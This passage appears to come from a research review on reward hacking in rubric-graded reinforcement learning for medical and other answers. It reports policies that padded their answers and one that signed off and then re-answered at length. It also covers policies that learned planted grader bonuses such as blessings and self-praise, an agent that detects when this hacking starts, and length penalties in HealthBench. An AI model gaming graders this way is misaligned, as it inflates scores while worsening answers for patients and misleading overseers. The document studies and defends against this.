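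Ryu and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5 model on the same medical data as Mahmoud and colleagues. GPT-5.4 judged each policy's answers against the original model's without using the rubric.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Preferred to the original model | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
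| Coverage, plus criteria for necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Grader's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The policy trained on coverage alone sometimes finished an answer, signed off as "Qwen", and then answered the same question again in more detail. FORK stopped this behaviour and kept most of the gain in coverage. With β at 1.25, coverage was 35.8%, the same as with the usual reward, and precision was 49.0%. On HealthBench prompts, the judge preferred FORK's answers to the original model's 74.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for answers from the policy trained on coverage alone.

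Adding two general criteria for necessity and correctness made almost no difference. ProRubric's extra criterion helped more, perhaps because it carried as much weight as a whole group of ordinary criteria. Asking a grader which of two answers was better overall produced nearly as high a preference rate as FORK, but much less coverage. FORK's advantage is therefore in keeping the useful content while removing the padding. FORK doesn't seem to have made the policy more knowledgeable, as the policy's factual correctness was rated 4.81 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for the original model and 3.77 for the policy trained with the coverage reward.

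### Other fields and other judges

Training on coverage alone did less damage in science. Ryu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's 38.6% of the time on science prompts, and FORK raised this to 61.5%. Answers had also grown less, to about 4,500 characters.

ProRubric compared four fields using the same four general criteria, such as adapting to the user and avoiding repetition. It also had two judges compare answers without a rubric. The preference rates leave out ties and cases where a judge's choice changed when the answers swapped places.

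| Field | Change in appropriateness, criteria added up | Change with ProRubric | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers original model to usual method | GPT-5.6-luna prefers original model to usual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0% | 1% |

Writing improved on every measure. Naming a rubric item without developing it earned only 1.3 points in writing, compared with 7.3 in medicine, so the policy had less incentive to make superficial additions. But adding unrequested substance earned almost as many points in writing as in medicine, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not establish why the texts improved.

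The two judges reached opposite conclusions about the science answers. After training, the answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the extra material worth the length while GPT-5.6-luna did not. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers to the original model's about two thirds of the time, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the original model's 80% of the time.

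A judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. When Ryu and colleagues changed the instructions, the preference rate for one variant of FORK rose from 14.3% to 65.2%. They did not repeat this test for the ordinary coverage reward, so its rate of 3.1% could also depend on the wording.

None of these studies had clinicians compare the trained policies' answers with the original model's. Physicians wrote the consensus criteria, and experts helped to check the graders on answers from other models. But a doctor might weigh a missing referral against three pages of correct advice differently from any of these judges. The best-supported finding is that the medical answers became much longer and less focused, while it is less certain how much worse they are for patients.

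### Finding when the hacking begins

In ordinary training, the grader's flaws are unknown, so it is hard to tell when a policy starts exploiting them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a known flaw through a second grader, which gave a bonus of 0.5 to any answer with a chosen feature. The feature could be particular words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the answer itself or a fixed layout. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with each flaw in turn, on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks.

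Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction-following tasks and the fixed layout in HealthBench, perhaps because the policy seldom produced these features there and so was rarely rewarded for them. Hacking started sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, since training then rewarded both together. On HealthBench it began at about step 68 for blessings, step 91 for particular words and step 460 for self-praise. A trial of 300 steps would therefore have missed the self-praise problem, which did the most damage. It left the policy's HealthBench score at 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a flaw in the reward.

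Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in the training records. It is given the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the hidden bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut the policy might have learned, and searches for the step where that shortcut became common. The best version's estimates of that step were off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs, because a blessing at the end of one answer looks harmless until most answers include one.

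This comparison covers only runs where hacking took place, so it doesn't measure false alarms. Real graders also have several flaws at once, and the start of a gradual increase in padding may be harder to pinpoint than the first use of a new catchphrase. But the method needs only records that developers already keep, and it could help experts choose which answers to read first.

### Length penalties in health evaluations

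Newer health evaluations have started to correct for length. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that longer answers have more chances to meet HealthBench's criteria, so a developer can raise the score without making answers more useful. To estimate the effect, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity levels. It now subtracts 2.99 points from a HealthBench score for every 500 characters above 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers.

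Adjusting scores for answer length can change the ranking of models. GPT-5.1 had the highest unadjusted score of the five models listed, at 64.2, but its answers averaged 4,222 characters. After the adjustment, it lost 13.3 points and fell to last place, with 50.9. GPT-5.5, whose answers averaged 2,313 characters, lost only 1.9 points.

The same correction would remove most of the improvement that Mahmoud and colleagues measured on HealthBench with their strong grader. In their detailed analysis, the policy's score rose from 21.2 to 30.8 while its answers grew by 1,377 characters. At OpenAI's rate, the extra length accounts for 8.2 of the 9.6 points. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from OpenAI's own models and a slightly different version of the test.

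On the consensus criteria, the penalty is only 0.20 points per 500 characters. Extra length therefore does little to raise that score, so the score is a useful check on a policy trained with longer rubrics. A length penalty can't replace that check, because it deducts as much for a useful warning as for padding of the same length. Under the main test's penalty, a 1,000-character reply that never tells the parent to get urgent care would gain about six points.
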